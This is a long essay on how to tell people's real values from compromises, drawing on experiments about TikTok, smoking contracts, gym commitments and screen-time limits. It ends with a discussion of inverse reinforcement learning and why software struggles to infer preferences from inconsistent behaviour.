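A student who would be happier if TikTok didn't exist may still use it, because using it leaves her the equivalent of $24 worse off than if it didn't exist, while staying off it when others use it would leave her $79 worse off. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average for the others to leave, which also suggests that being left out is unpleasant.

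In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) describe a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, though they would prefer it not to exist. When they asked users who wanted a world without their platform why they stayed, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of those on TikTok mentioned addiction, so some of them may also have struggled with self-control.

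If the answers are right, a student's hours on TikTok show that she would rather be there than be the only one absent, but not that she values TikTok or is even better off because it exists. Her use can be a compromise equilibrium between her dislike of the platform and her wish to be where her friends are.

Students would also find it hard to escape by agreeing to quit together. The average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave after the others had received an offer to leave. The researchers suggest that some people may enjoy being among the few who still have access. If so, each student would be tempted to break the agreement once the others kept it.

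The main objection is that the researchers never carried out the collective plan, because they never recruited the required more than two-thirds of students at any university. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of this happening at about 45% on average. Even then, only one randomly chosen student at each university would have decided for everyone. A student could therefore say she would pay $100 to get rid of Instagram, perhaps just to express annoyance with it, at almost no risk of having to pay. Students who thought the plan more likely didn't value the platform any more highly, which somewhat weakens the objection.

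The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether users would prefer a world without their platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes but only 33% of TikTok users did. This reverses the ranking from the dollar answers, in which TikTok looked like the worse trap. A student could want a month's break on campus without wanting to abolish TikTok, but the difference between the two sets of answers makes it unwise to treat 60% as the share of users who are trapped.

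The participants weren't typical either. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join the part of the study with payments, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

A valuation for a whole group can also include opinions about other people. A student might pay to get her friends off their phones, or to hurt a technology company she dislikes. To test for this, the researchers repeated the study with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users valued these apps less when everyone had to give them up than when only they did, so such opinions may have had some effect. But the average value was still clearly positive, which suggests that a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the negative values for TikTok and Instagram.

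Removing one platform might just move the problem to another. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left it. Students who left TikTok together could soon end up on another app because their peers were using it.

### The fox and the grapes

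The students who would pay to be rid of TikTok still know what they prefer, but social pressure can also change the preference itself. Prentice and Miller found that male students' private attitudes to drinking moved over time towards the attitude they wrongly thought was average. Kuran argues that something similar can happen to a whole society, because people who hide their views distort the public discussion that shapes others' private opinions.

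In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to the available options. In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we measure his welfare by how well his preferences are satisfied, he loses nothing by going without the grapes. Elster objected that the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him. People's attitudes can change in a similar way after they choose between options, but the fox never had a choice.

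Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less. A Stoic who can't afford luxuries may train himself not to miss them, and he knows what he is doing and why. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, and he would probably deny that the height of the branch influenced it.

Removing the pressure may therefore change nothing at first. In the spring model, the daughter starts visiting more as soon as her resentment disappears, because her sense of duty has been pulling on her all along. But the fox no longer wants grapes, so he may walk past even if someone lowers the branch. A woman who wanted to live abroad at 25, but had to stay and look after a relative, may have decided long ago that travel is overrated. If she is free to go at 45 and stays at home, that is weak evidence that the obstacle never mattered. She may now have a settled taste for home, which may last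 or may weaken after a few holidays.

This may also limit what we can learn from correcting people's beliefs about each other. Schroeder and Prentice chose new students partly because they had not yet settled into a pattern of drinking on campus. A final-year student who had come to like heavy drinking might carry on even after learning that most of his friends had doubts about it.

Discounting adaptive preferences can seem paternalistic. Edelman (2021) raises the general worry in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* by asking whether we should trust people's choices if they know best about their own lives. Looking for something behind those choices risks imposing supposedly better values on the people who made them. Almost everyone's preferences have also adapted to their circumstances. A man who at fifteen gave up hope of becoming a concert pianist may love teaching the piano, and it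 would be insulting to tell him that he doesn't really love it.

Outsiders can also mistake a bargain for a wish that people have adapted to their circumstances. The philosopher Uma Narayan discussed women in a Sufi community in Delhi who live in seclusion and wear the veil. They complained that veiling was uncomfortable and that seclusion had limited their education, but they also valued the modesty and social standing that went with it. Narayan thought they were bargaining with their circumstances and knew what they were giving up. Someone who assumed that the women had learned to want the veil would have overlooked their complaints and their reasons.

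Edelman would ask people more about how they chose. He imagines Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job so that her children can eat, and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that belief guided her search, she should be able to describe various ways she considered of looking after her family. If she was desperate for any wage, she probably looked only at jobs. In that case, Edelman would not count the job as an expression of her values, and would ask whether she wishes her situation had been different. This avoids paternalism by relying on Janet's own account, but it would work less well for the fox, who would say his situation was fine.

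The charge of paternalism is strongest when someone uses the idea of adaptive preferences to overrule a choice, and much weaker when they offer people more options. Lowering the branch doesn't force the fox to eat the grapes, and if he still doesn't want them after trying them a few times, we have better reason to believe him. The Saudi researchers similarly told men what their neighbours thought and left them free to take the gift card. The students' problem with TikTok is harder to solve this way, because each of them is already free to leave. Closing the platform would help those who wanted everyone to leave, but it would also take it away from the 40% of users in the study who wouldn't have paid for that to happen.

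## Tests for telling a compromise from a value

The Saudi husbands' everyday behaviour revealed little about their views until researchers changed what the men believed about their neighbours. This fits Jessica Taylor's argument in *conditional revealed preference* that a claim about someone's values has to hold up in other situations. If that is right, we learn most by changing the situation and seeing what happens.

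Taylor contrasts this with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to ask what people would want if they knew far more and reasoned far better. Nobody can compute the answer, and it wouldn't predict how people who are still busy and forgetful would act after learning one new fact. The daughter's brother can instead tell her one new fact about their parents and see how she reacts.

To predict well what a drinker will do in a new situation, we have to consider his craving as well as his values. Changing the situation can show which motives sustain a pattern of behaviour, but finding out which of those motives he endorses takes a further test.

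### What each explanation predicts

Four visits a month could be the pattern of the woman with a settled taste, the busy mother who has made a considered trade-off, or the daughter in a compromise equilibrium. A fourth woman might visit that often only because her father pays her rent on condition that she visits every week. This is mere compliance, which means doing what another person demands and having no other reason to do it. The four women should respond differently to at least some changes in their circumstances.

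| Test | Settled taste | Considered trade-off | Compromise equilibrium | Mere compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one pressure | Still four visits | More or fewer visits | More or fewer visits | Still four, unless the demand ends |
| Offer to bind her later choices | No interest | Might bind herself to four | Might bind herself to another number | No interest |
| Tell her that her parents would be happy with two visits | Disappointment | She weighs it and may go less | Relief, and probably fewer visits | Relief, and two visits at most |
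| Let her choose the number secretly | Still four | Still four | Still four if both pressures are her own | No visits |
| Ask her to choose well in advance | Four | Four | Often another number, depending on her mood | Whatever her father demands |
| Ask which of her motives she would change | None | None, though she would like more time | Her guilt, her resentment or both | None, but she would like the demand to end |
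| Measure her strain at four visits | Low | Low, with some regret | Often high | Often high |

The first row assumes that the test removes a pressure the woman actually feels.

A woman who is content with four visits has little reason to restrict her future choices. The busy mother might still book her Sundays in advance to stop her boss from taking them. On a good day, the daughter might promise her mother six visits because she knows she would otherwise back out.

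Parents notice who comes to lunch, so a woman needs an excuse for missing it if her choice is to stay secret. Suppose each woman's employer lets her choose her weekend shifts, and she can tell her family that the employer chose them. The woman who visits for the rent will work every Sunday if her father accepts this excuse. The daughter might do the same if she mainly dreads what her family will think. If she would feel guilty even though her family would never find out, she will probably keep about four Sundays free.

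The changes should also be modest. Caplan's gun-to-the-head test can't separate these women, because a large enough threat would move all of them.

### Paying to be stopped

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to offer smokers a way to bind their later choices. A smoker who signed the contract opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about $1. For six months he could add money but not withdraw it, and then he took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back without interest. If he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

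Someone who is content to smoke has no financial reason to sign the contract, because he can only lose money. Of the 781 smokers offered it, 83 (11%) signed. They ended up depositing about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Before hearing about the contract, 29% of those who signed had said they wanted to stop now, compared with 16% of those who didn't sign. Signing is therefore fairly good evidence that a smoker doesn't endorse his smoking.

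Refusing the offer is much weaker evidence that a smoker endorses his smoking. About 73% of the smokers who received the offer had said they wanted to stop at some point, and even among those who wanted to stop now, fewer than one in five signed. A smoker may refuse because he distrusts the bank, has no money to spare or thinks he can stop without help. Convenience also mattered, since about 12% signed when a bank employee would collect deposits every week, but only 4% did when they would have to go to a branch.

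Two-thirds of the people who signed a contract to stop smoking failed the test after six months. People who were sure they could stop wouldn't have needed a contract, so failing the test doesn't show that they really wanted to smoke.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested people again after a year, with little warning and no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group. This suggests the contract helped people do what they wanted, but the signers can't account for all of the difference. In the largest wave, 515 smokers received the offer, and about 15 more passed than we would expect from the control group's results. Only nine of those who passed had signed. The researchers suggest that just knowing about the contract may have made quitting seem more possible, though chance could also explain a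 difference of this size. Karlan was president of the commitment website stickK and Zinman advised it, which makes independent replication more valuable.

### Removing an option one would refuse

The smokers had reason to fear they would give in. People may also want to remove an option they expect to resist, like the woman who would rather not see a burger on the menu. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for such people among 120 participants at New York University.

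Each participant wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. Participants then spent 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At each of five prompts, they had to type in the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would get paid for only four prompts.

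Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and freedom to decide during the task. Of the 120 participants, 43 ranked no access first, freedom second and guaranteed access last. We would expect this ranking from people who think they will resist the story but would rather not have to. Toussaert also asked what people would pay, in cents or extra minutes of work, for an arrangement they had ranked higher. Classifying people by these answers reduced the share with this ranking from 36% of participants to 23%.

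A random draw left 87 participants free to decide whether to read the story, including many who had asked not to have the choice. Of the 27 who had given the ranking above, only one read it. When participants were classified by payment, 15 of the 16 who had wanted the story out of reach left it alone, as did 25 of the 28 who hadn't minded. The two groups behaved almost identically while they worked, but their earlier choices showed different preferences about having access to the story.

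A woman who thinks she has a one-in-five chance of giving in would also rank no access first and freedom second, even if resisting wouldn't be a strain. To check whether this explained the ranking, Toussaert offered participants $2 for correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would do. Only one of the 43 guessed that this person would read the story.

The evidence that resisting was a strain is weaker. Among people with no access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who could choose whether to read it. But people who wanted no access tended to do better at the task. After Toussaert controlled for this, the difference was nearly as large but only marginally significant.

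*Information and Temptation* (2023) extended the method to information that people might rather not see. Participants learned that they would have a chance to find out whether claiming a bonus payment had reduced a donation to charity. Almost half had strict preferences between the menus, although the information couldn't help them decide anything. So the method works for more than gossip. But both experiments concern brief temptations, and habits that have lasted for years may be different.

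### Contracts for more and for less

People may also accept a commitment by mistake. *Who chooses commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The condition could never earn them more money, so it should appeal only to people who want a push to exercise. Yet 49% chose it, while 64% chose a similar contract for 8 visits and 32% chose one for 16.

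The researchers also offered members contracts that paid $80 only if they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Few people need help to avoid the gym, but 27% to 34% accepted these contracts. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. If people were equally likely to take either kind of contract by mistake, mistakes would account for more than half of the demand for the contract to go at least 12 times.

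Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth or tended to accept any new offer. They found no sign that members had confused the two kinds of contract or hadn't taken the decision seriously. Ambivalence could also produce this pattern. The daughter, who tells her brother one thing and her friend another, might sign both kinds of contract. It is hard to believe that so many gym members were torn in this way, but the experiment doesn't rule it out for some.

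Some members learned how often they had been going and that people at this gym usually overestimated their future visits. This information made them less interested in contracts that committed them to go more, perhaps because they now expected to miss the target and lose the $80. If the contracts mainly attracted people who understood their own weakness, we might expect the information to increase demand.

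Carrera and colleagues also tried a more careful measure. Suppose a woman expects to go to the gym eight times, and someone offers to raise her payment for each visit by 10 cents. If she is happy with how often she expects to go, the offer is worth about 80 cents to her. If she would pay $1 for it, the extra 20 cents shows that she values the push to go more often. Some people overstate the offer's worth and others understate it, but these errors tend to cancel out in the average.

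On this measure, members valued getting themselves to the gym at $1.78 per extra visit, so many of them probably wanted to exercise more. But whether a person took a contract had little to do with how much they valued being pushed to go. To find out whether the daughter would like to be bound, someone should therefore offer her contracts in both directions and ask what each is worth to her, as well as whether she accepts it.

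### Happiness when cigarettes cost more

A penalty can also help people who never asked for it. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, compared two explanations of smoking. In the first, smokers have weighed the pleasure against the harm, and a tax just raises the price of something they like. In the second, they want to smoke less but can't, and a tax helps them. Both predict that people will smoke less when the price rises, so we can't tell from cigarette sales which is right. But a tax should make smokers less happy if the first is right, and may make them happier if the second is.

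Gruber and Mullainathan used surveys from the United States between 1973 and 1998 and from Canada between 1985 and 1998, where states and provinces had changed their cigarette taxes at different times. They predicted how likely each person was to smoke from characteristics like age, education and income, then checked whether likely smokers became happier relative to other people when taxes rose. They used predicted smoking because some people would have quit after a tax rise and dropped out of a comparison of actual smokers.

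Higher cigarette taxes made likely smokers happier in both countries. In the United States, each extra cent of tax reduced the share of likely smokers who were "not too happy" by 0.156 percentage points, so a 50-cent tax would reduce it by about 8 points. That is roughly the difference in unhappiness between the poorest and richest quarters of the population. Allowing for taxes on beer, petrol and general sales barely changed the result.

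The effect is so large that it is hard to accept at face value. Gruber and Mullainathan calculated that, if the relationship held throughout, a 60% fall in smoking would remove all unhappiness among American smokers. Smoking may make people miserable, but smokers are also unhappy for other reasons.

Later studies also conflict. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, analysed surveys of 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions. They found that higher prices made likely smokers less satisfied with their lives, including those who wanted to stop, while smoking bans made smokers who wanted to stop more satisfied. Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, used almost 20 years of British data on individuals. According to Frontier Economics' *New research finds evidence that tobacco tax increases can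 improve smokers’ well-being*, they found that taxes modestly benefited likely smokers but bans did not.

Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers make the comparison. Suppose well-being falls by three points among non-smokers after a tax rise, but by one point among smokers. Smokers have gained two points relative to non-smokers, but they are less happy than before. Odermatt and Stutzer argue that an earlier version of the British study has this problem, and that the overall effect of the tax on smokers was unclear.

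Even a clear fall in happiness after a cigarette tax wouldn't show that smokers endorsed smoking. Smokers who don't realise they have a self-control problem will see the tax only as an added expense. Those who find cigarettes hard to resist will still have to resist them at the higher price, as long as they can afford them. A ban can help them more if it removes cigarettes from the places where they are tempted, which may be why the European smokers who wanted to stop benefited from bans but not from higher prices.

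### Three weeks with less Instagram

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested a temporary incentive and limits that people set for themselves. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), a brief by the same economists, describes an experiment with 1,933 participants. Some earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Some received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, and they usually couldn't override those limits immediately. Brookings' summary, also titled *Digital addiction*, lists the platforms as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

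People continued to use social media less after the payments ended, which Allcott and colleagues took as evidence that the platforms are habit-forming. But a lasting change doesn't prove that people had wanted to use them less all along. In the veto model, the daughter also stays at a new number of visits after an emergency forces her to change. And three weeks with less Instagram may have given some participants new ways to spend an evening, which they then preferred.

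The limits are better evidence of what people wanted beforehand, because nobody paid participants for setting them. People who could set limits reduced their use substantially. In the economists' model, self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, so a typical person who spends 100 minutes a day on these apps would spend about 69 without such problems. The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as on what people did.

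Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that the payments and the limits both brought people's screen time closer to what they said was ideal. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or use them to procrastinate. These answers suggest that people had been using their phones more than they wanted, though people who have just taken part in a study about cutting down may feel they ought to report a benefit.

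We learn less about what people want from limits they can easily ignore. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites Apple's Screen Time as a tool with this weakness, and notes that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) points out that the effects of such tools vary with people's motivation and compliance. A man who dismisses his limit every night may have decided that he doesn't want it, or he may still want it but find it too weak. If he can't get round the limit, his keeping to it shows nothing about what he wants either, although his decision to set it still shows something.

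Refusing a limit is also ambiguous. A student who would pay to have everyone on campus leave TikTok may still refuse a limit on her own use, because she would miss what her friends could still see.

### Two tests for the daughter

The daughter's brother can't run a large experiment, but he could learn a lot from two of the tests in the table. He could first ask her which of her motives she would change if she could. Then, for two months, he could try to remove whatever she says stops her from visiting more or less often.

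The woman with a settled taste wouldn't change her motives, and she would make four visits over the two months. The busy mother wouldn't change hers either, since she is glad to love her parents and take her job seriously. But if her employer gave her two easier months, she would visit more. The daughter would like to be rid of her guilt or her resentment. If she named her resentment and her parents then stopped remarking on her job, she would also visit more. The woman who visits for the rent would keep her motives but remove her father's condition, and if he dropped it, she would stop visiting.

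Removing a pressure can't distinguish the busy mother from the daughter, because both were balancing two pulls. Asking whether each woman wants to change her motives can tell those two apart, but not the busy mother and the woman with a settled taste, since neither wants to change hers. Together, the two tests give a different result for each of the four women.

The second test also checks the answer to the first. If the daughter has talked herself into liking four visits a month, she may tell her brother that she wouldn't change anything, then find herself going six times once the remarks stop. He might still confuse her with the busy mother, but he would know that she doesn't have a settled taste for four.

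Caplan would object to giving the first answer much weight. Writing on Econlib, he accepts that many alcoholics would press a button to remove their craving for alcohol, but argues that, given those cravings, they prefer to keep drinking heavily. But someone who simply loves whisky wouldn't want to press the button, so the answer still distinguishes him from a man who doesn't endorse his drinking.

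If the brother is still unsure, he could offer to take over two of his sister's four Sundays for three months under a fixed rota. The busy mother would miss her parents. The daughter might feel better than she has for years, because she would no longer have to decide each week whether she was doing enough. She might also feel guilty about accepting the offer, so he should ask her how she feels on the first free Sunday and again some weeks later.

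### What the tests leave open

A trial can change the preferences it tests. After two months without remarks about her job, the daughter might become fond of Sunday lunch. Her brother couldn't easily tell this new fondness from an old wish to visit that resentment had held back. It would help to ask her before the trial what she expects to do, as Toussaert did with the story. If she predicts that she will visit more once the remarks stop, the wish was probably there already. If she predicts no change and then visits more, he can't tell whether she misjudged herself or changed.

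People may also endorse what they think others expect them to. The smokers on Mindanao heard about the contract from a bank employee who had just given them a leaflet on the dangers of smoking, and some may have signed because it felt awkward to refuse. The daughter's brother is particularly badly placed to ask her about her motives, because she knows which answer he would like. She could answer a stranger more freely. But if she has heard all her life that good daughters don't resent their parents, she may want to lose her resentment for that reason even when nobody is asking.

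Even if all the tests suggest that the daughter is in a compromise equilibrium, she may have good reason to stay in it. Her parents may never stop making remarks, and she may never stop feeling guilty. As long as both continue, four may be the best number available to her.

If she thinks this through and decides to continue, the arrangement starts to look like a considered trade-off, though her strain is as high as before and she would still rather have different feelings. It seems to be one if she thinks her resentment is a fair reason to stay away sometimes, because she is then balancing two aims that she accepts. But if she sees the resentment as something she has to put up with, like the length of the drive, she endorses four visits only as a way of coping with it. She may not know which view she holds.

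Her brother should be careful about breaking up the arrangement in either case. The gym contract for 12 visits led people to exercise about 3.5 more times over four weeks, but Carrera and colleagues estimated that it left those who chose it almost $19 worse off on average.

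## Inferring human values from inconsistent behaviour

The daughter's brother can ask her questions, and he knows what guilt feels like. A calendar assistant or a video site usually has little more than records of what she did, and it has to act on what it infers from them.

The standard method for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward, a numerical score for what happens, and a machine learns by trial and error to earn a high total. This works for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1, but it is hard to write a score for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it sensible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with the methods economists use to estimate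 preferences from choices over time. Both approaches assume that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs.

The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. A machine that has learned such a reward can also plan for situations that aren't in its data, which is difficult for one that only copies people. The rationality assumption is fairly safe for route choice, because most drivers have no deep conflict about how to get to work.

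### A reward for four visits

Nobody is perfectly consistent, so researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(βU(c))

where U(c) is its value to the person and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never makes a mistake.

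Suppose the daughter makes four visits in 80% of months, three in 10% and five in 10%. With β set to 1, four visits must be worth ln 8, or about 2.1, more to her than three or five. The software therefore treats four visits as what she wants and the other 20% of months as mistakes.

A calendar assistant that acted on this reward would decline a fifth lunch with her parents and rebook a cancelled one, enforcing a compromise between her guilt and her resentment. If her parents stopped remarking on her job and she began to visit more, the assistant would at first treat the extra visits as mistakes and steer her back to four.

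Akrasia causes the same problem. Suppose a man means to be asleep by eleven but watches videos until one on most nights. Random mistakes cancel out as the record grows, but his are all in the same direction, so more data only strengthens the software's inference that he likes staying up. The software then treats the few nights when he is asleep by eleven as errors.

Newer methods tolerate more error, but not as much as in the daughter's case. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for people whose behaviour fits a reward close to their true one, such as someone slightly mistaken about the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from people who are still learning how to get what they want. That doesn't describe the daughter, who has been making this drive for years and is no closer to visiting gladly.

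### Five explanations of one diary

Software might do better if it could learn people's irrationality along with their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, so

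p(R) = π

At best, the software knows her policy π and has to work out her planner p and her reward R. But any reward is compatible with her policy, because some planner would turn that reward into exactly what she does. At least five combinations of planner and reward fit the daughter's diary.

| Planner | Reward | Visits a month |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 for four visits, 0 for any other number | 4 |
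| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 for four visits, 0 for any other number | 4 |
| Makes four visits whatever the reward | 0 for everything | 4 |
| Gives way to guilt and resentment | High for glad visits, low for strained ones | 4 |
| The reverse of giving way to guilt and resentment | Low for glad visits, high for strained ones | 4 |

The reverse of a planner does with any reward what the original would do with its negative. If the software reverses both the planner and the reward, the two changes cancel:

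(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A woman who longs to visit gladly but is bad at getting what she wants would behave exactly like one who longs for strained visits and is bad at getting those.

Even if people were perfectly rational, several rewards could fit the same behaviour, but researchers could rule many out by watching people in new situations. New observations don't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the software already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation. Their result therefore also applies to tests such as removing a pressure or offering a contract. The brother can learn more about his sister's policy from these tests, but he can interpret them only because he already has some idea of how wants lead to actions.

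When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. If a planner and reward fit the daughter, running the planner on the reward produces her policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But a program can build each of the top three rows of the table from her policy by adding one short instruction, such as "give a score of 1 to whatever she does", so those rows are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate the account based on guilt and resentment from its opposite either.

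They also conjecture that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the crude ones, because it would have to specify how much each bias affects each decision, including why an arbitrary number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The other results depend on a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

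If the software can't rule out any reward, then any course of action it takes could lose at least half as much as the riskiest one could. In practice, no engineer will build an assistant that assumes people want the opposite of what they pursue. The likelier mistake is the one in the top row of the table, which counts whatever the daughter does as what she wants. A designer who assumes that people are rational will make this mistake without noticing.

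### Where the missing assumption could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the software needs a normative assumption about what rewards people are likely to have or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't work out what ought to be from what is. But they don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that software could use.

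However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and between individuals. The daughter's brother might call her resentment a bias and her best friend call it good sense. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

Software could also infer values from what people say. Speech is behaviour too, so this works only if we assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. That is probably the most useful assumption for the daughter, but she tells her brother one thing and her friend another. People can also be wrong about what they will want in the future. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives the example of someone who wants apples today and expects to want them tomorrow, but will want oranges instead.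 The post recommends assessing preferences over time rather than asking once.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made an early attempt to supply the assumption using known biases. Their program inferred a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In their example, Alice prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but the shortest route to the café passes the shop. She sets off for the café but ends up eating doughnuts, because she discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically and didn't expect to be tempted. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route.

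The program also inferred the preferences of someone who ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. It estimated a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. People's judgments were similar to the program's. When 120 people rated explanations for the two routes, they gave the highest scores to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation for Beth's. Before rating them, they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café.

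A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds. The program also defines a person's preference as the value she places on each meal before any discount for delay. This is a normative assumption, which someone who thinks the doughnut in Alice's hand shows what she really wants would reject. The program would do less well with the daughter because it checks only for temptation and false beliefs. It could explain her four visits as a taste for four or as noise, but it couldn't represent them as a compromise.

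Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that any list of known biases may leave out important ones. They suggest assuming more broadly that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Habits then make sense as a way to save the effort of planning, and decisions that people thought about for longer count as better evidence. This assumption makes the anti-rational explanations unlikely, since saving effort wouldn't lead anyone to pick the worst option reliably. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version of this idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to carry out. The assumption also explains some mistakes better than others. The daughter isn't short of time to think about her visits, and more thought might not make her feel less guilty.

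Researchers can recover preferences exactly, even from people who choose badly, if the setting is structured enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves this for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. For example, a doctor might have to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill, and the software estimates how much worse she thinks it is to miss an illness than to treat a healthy person. This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's because the setting already limits what her preferences can be.

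Watching may not be enough even if the software knows which bias to look for. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied people who learn from experience but misperceive some of it. Suppose a woman's favourite café serves good meals 40% of the time, but she experiences half of the bad ones as good. Her meals then seem good

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

or 70% of the time. She will choose cafés exactly as an unbiased woman would if that café really served good meals 70% of the time, provided the two start with the same expectations and learn in the same way. Biechy and colleagues proved that software which sees only their choices can't do better than guessing which woman is biased.

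They also proved that an intervention can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news more heavily the more confident they are. If the software makes the café serve enough bad meals in a row, an unbiased customer will stop going, while a biased one who was confident enough at the start will probably keep going. The test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on what she expects. The test also requires the software to deliberately make things worse for her, and it reveals only how she learns, not whether she would want to learn differently.

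### Longer sessions, worse evenings

A media company can misread its users even if it only wants to make them happy. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, they model a user as two systems. The reflective one decides whether to open the app and would like to stop at some point, but the impulsive one sometimes starts the next video before the reflective one can act. The average session and the user's average net benefit from it are

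T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

where T is the number of videos watched and S is the benefit as the reflective system judges it. The chance that he still wants more after each video is q, and p is the chance that a video is tempting enough to make him watch the next one on impulse. A video is worth v to him while he still wants to watch, and W is the value of what he could be doing instead, such as sleeping. If S would be negative, he doesn't open the app at all.

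Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8 for the man who means to be asleep by eleven. He wants five videos on average, and the company gradually makes them more tempting.

| Chance of continuing on impulse (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees his sessions double in length, and then he quits. If it had instead made videos he wanted more of, raising q to 0.9 with no impulsive watching, he would also have watched ten videos, and his benefit would have been 10. The company can't tell from the length of his sessions which change it has made.

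If more tempting videos are also more enjoyable, the man's viewing and his benefit can rise together up to a point. The model's three designers openly assume that the reflective system's preferences are his actual ones. A Cynic about akrasia would instead treat the impulsive system's preferences as his actual ones.

The man could try to teach the app what he wants by turning down tempting videos, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* shows why this is hard. Suppose a tempting video keeps him for 20 minutes on average and a useful one for five. Even if he accepts every useful video, he has to refuse the tempting ones more than three-quarters of the time for the useful ones to hold his attention longer overall. He also gives up some enjoyment each time he refuses, so the effort is worthwhile only if he looks far enough ahead. A button for showing disinterest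 would make teaching the app much easier, even if pressing it took a little effort.

Twitter found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform when its algorithm chooses their tweets. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well engagement matches what people say they want in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list they came from.

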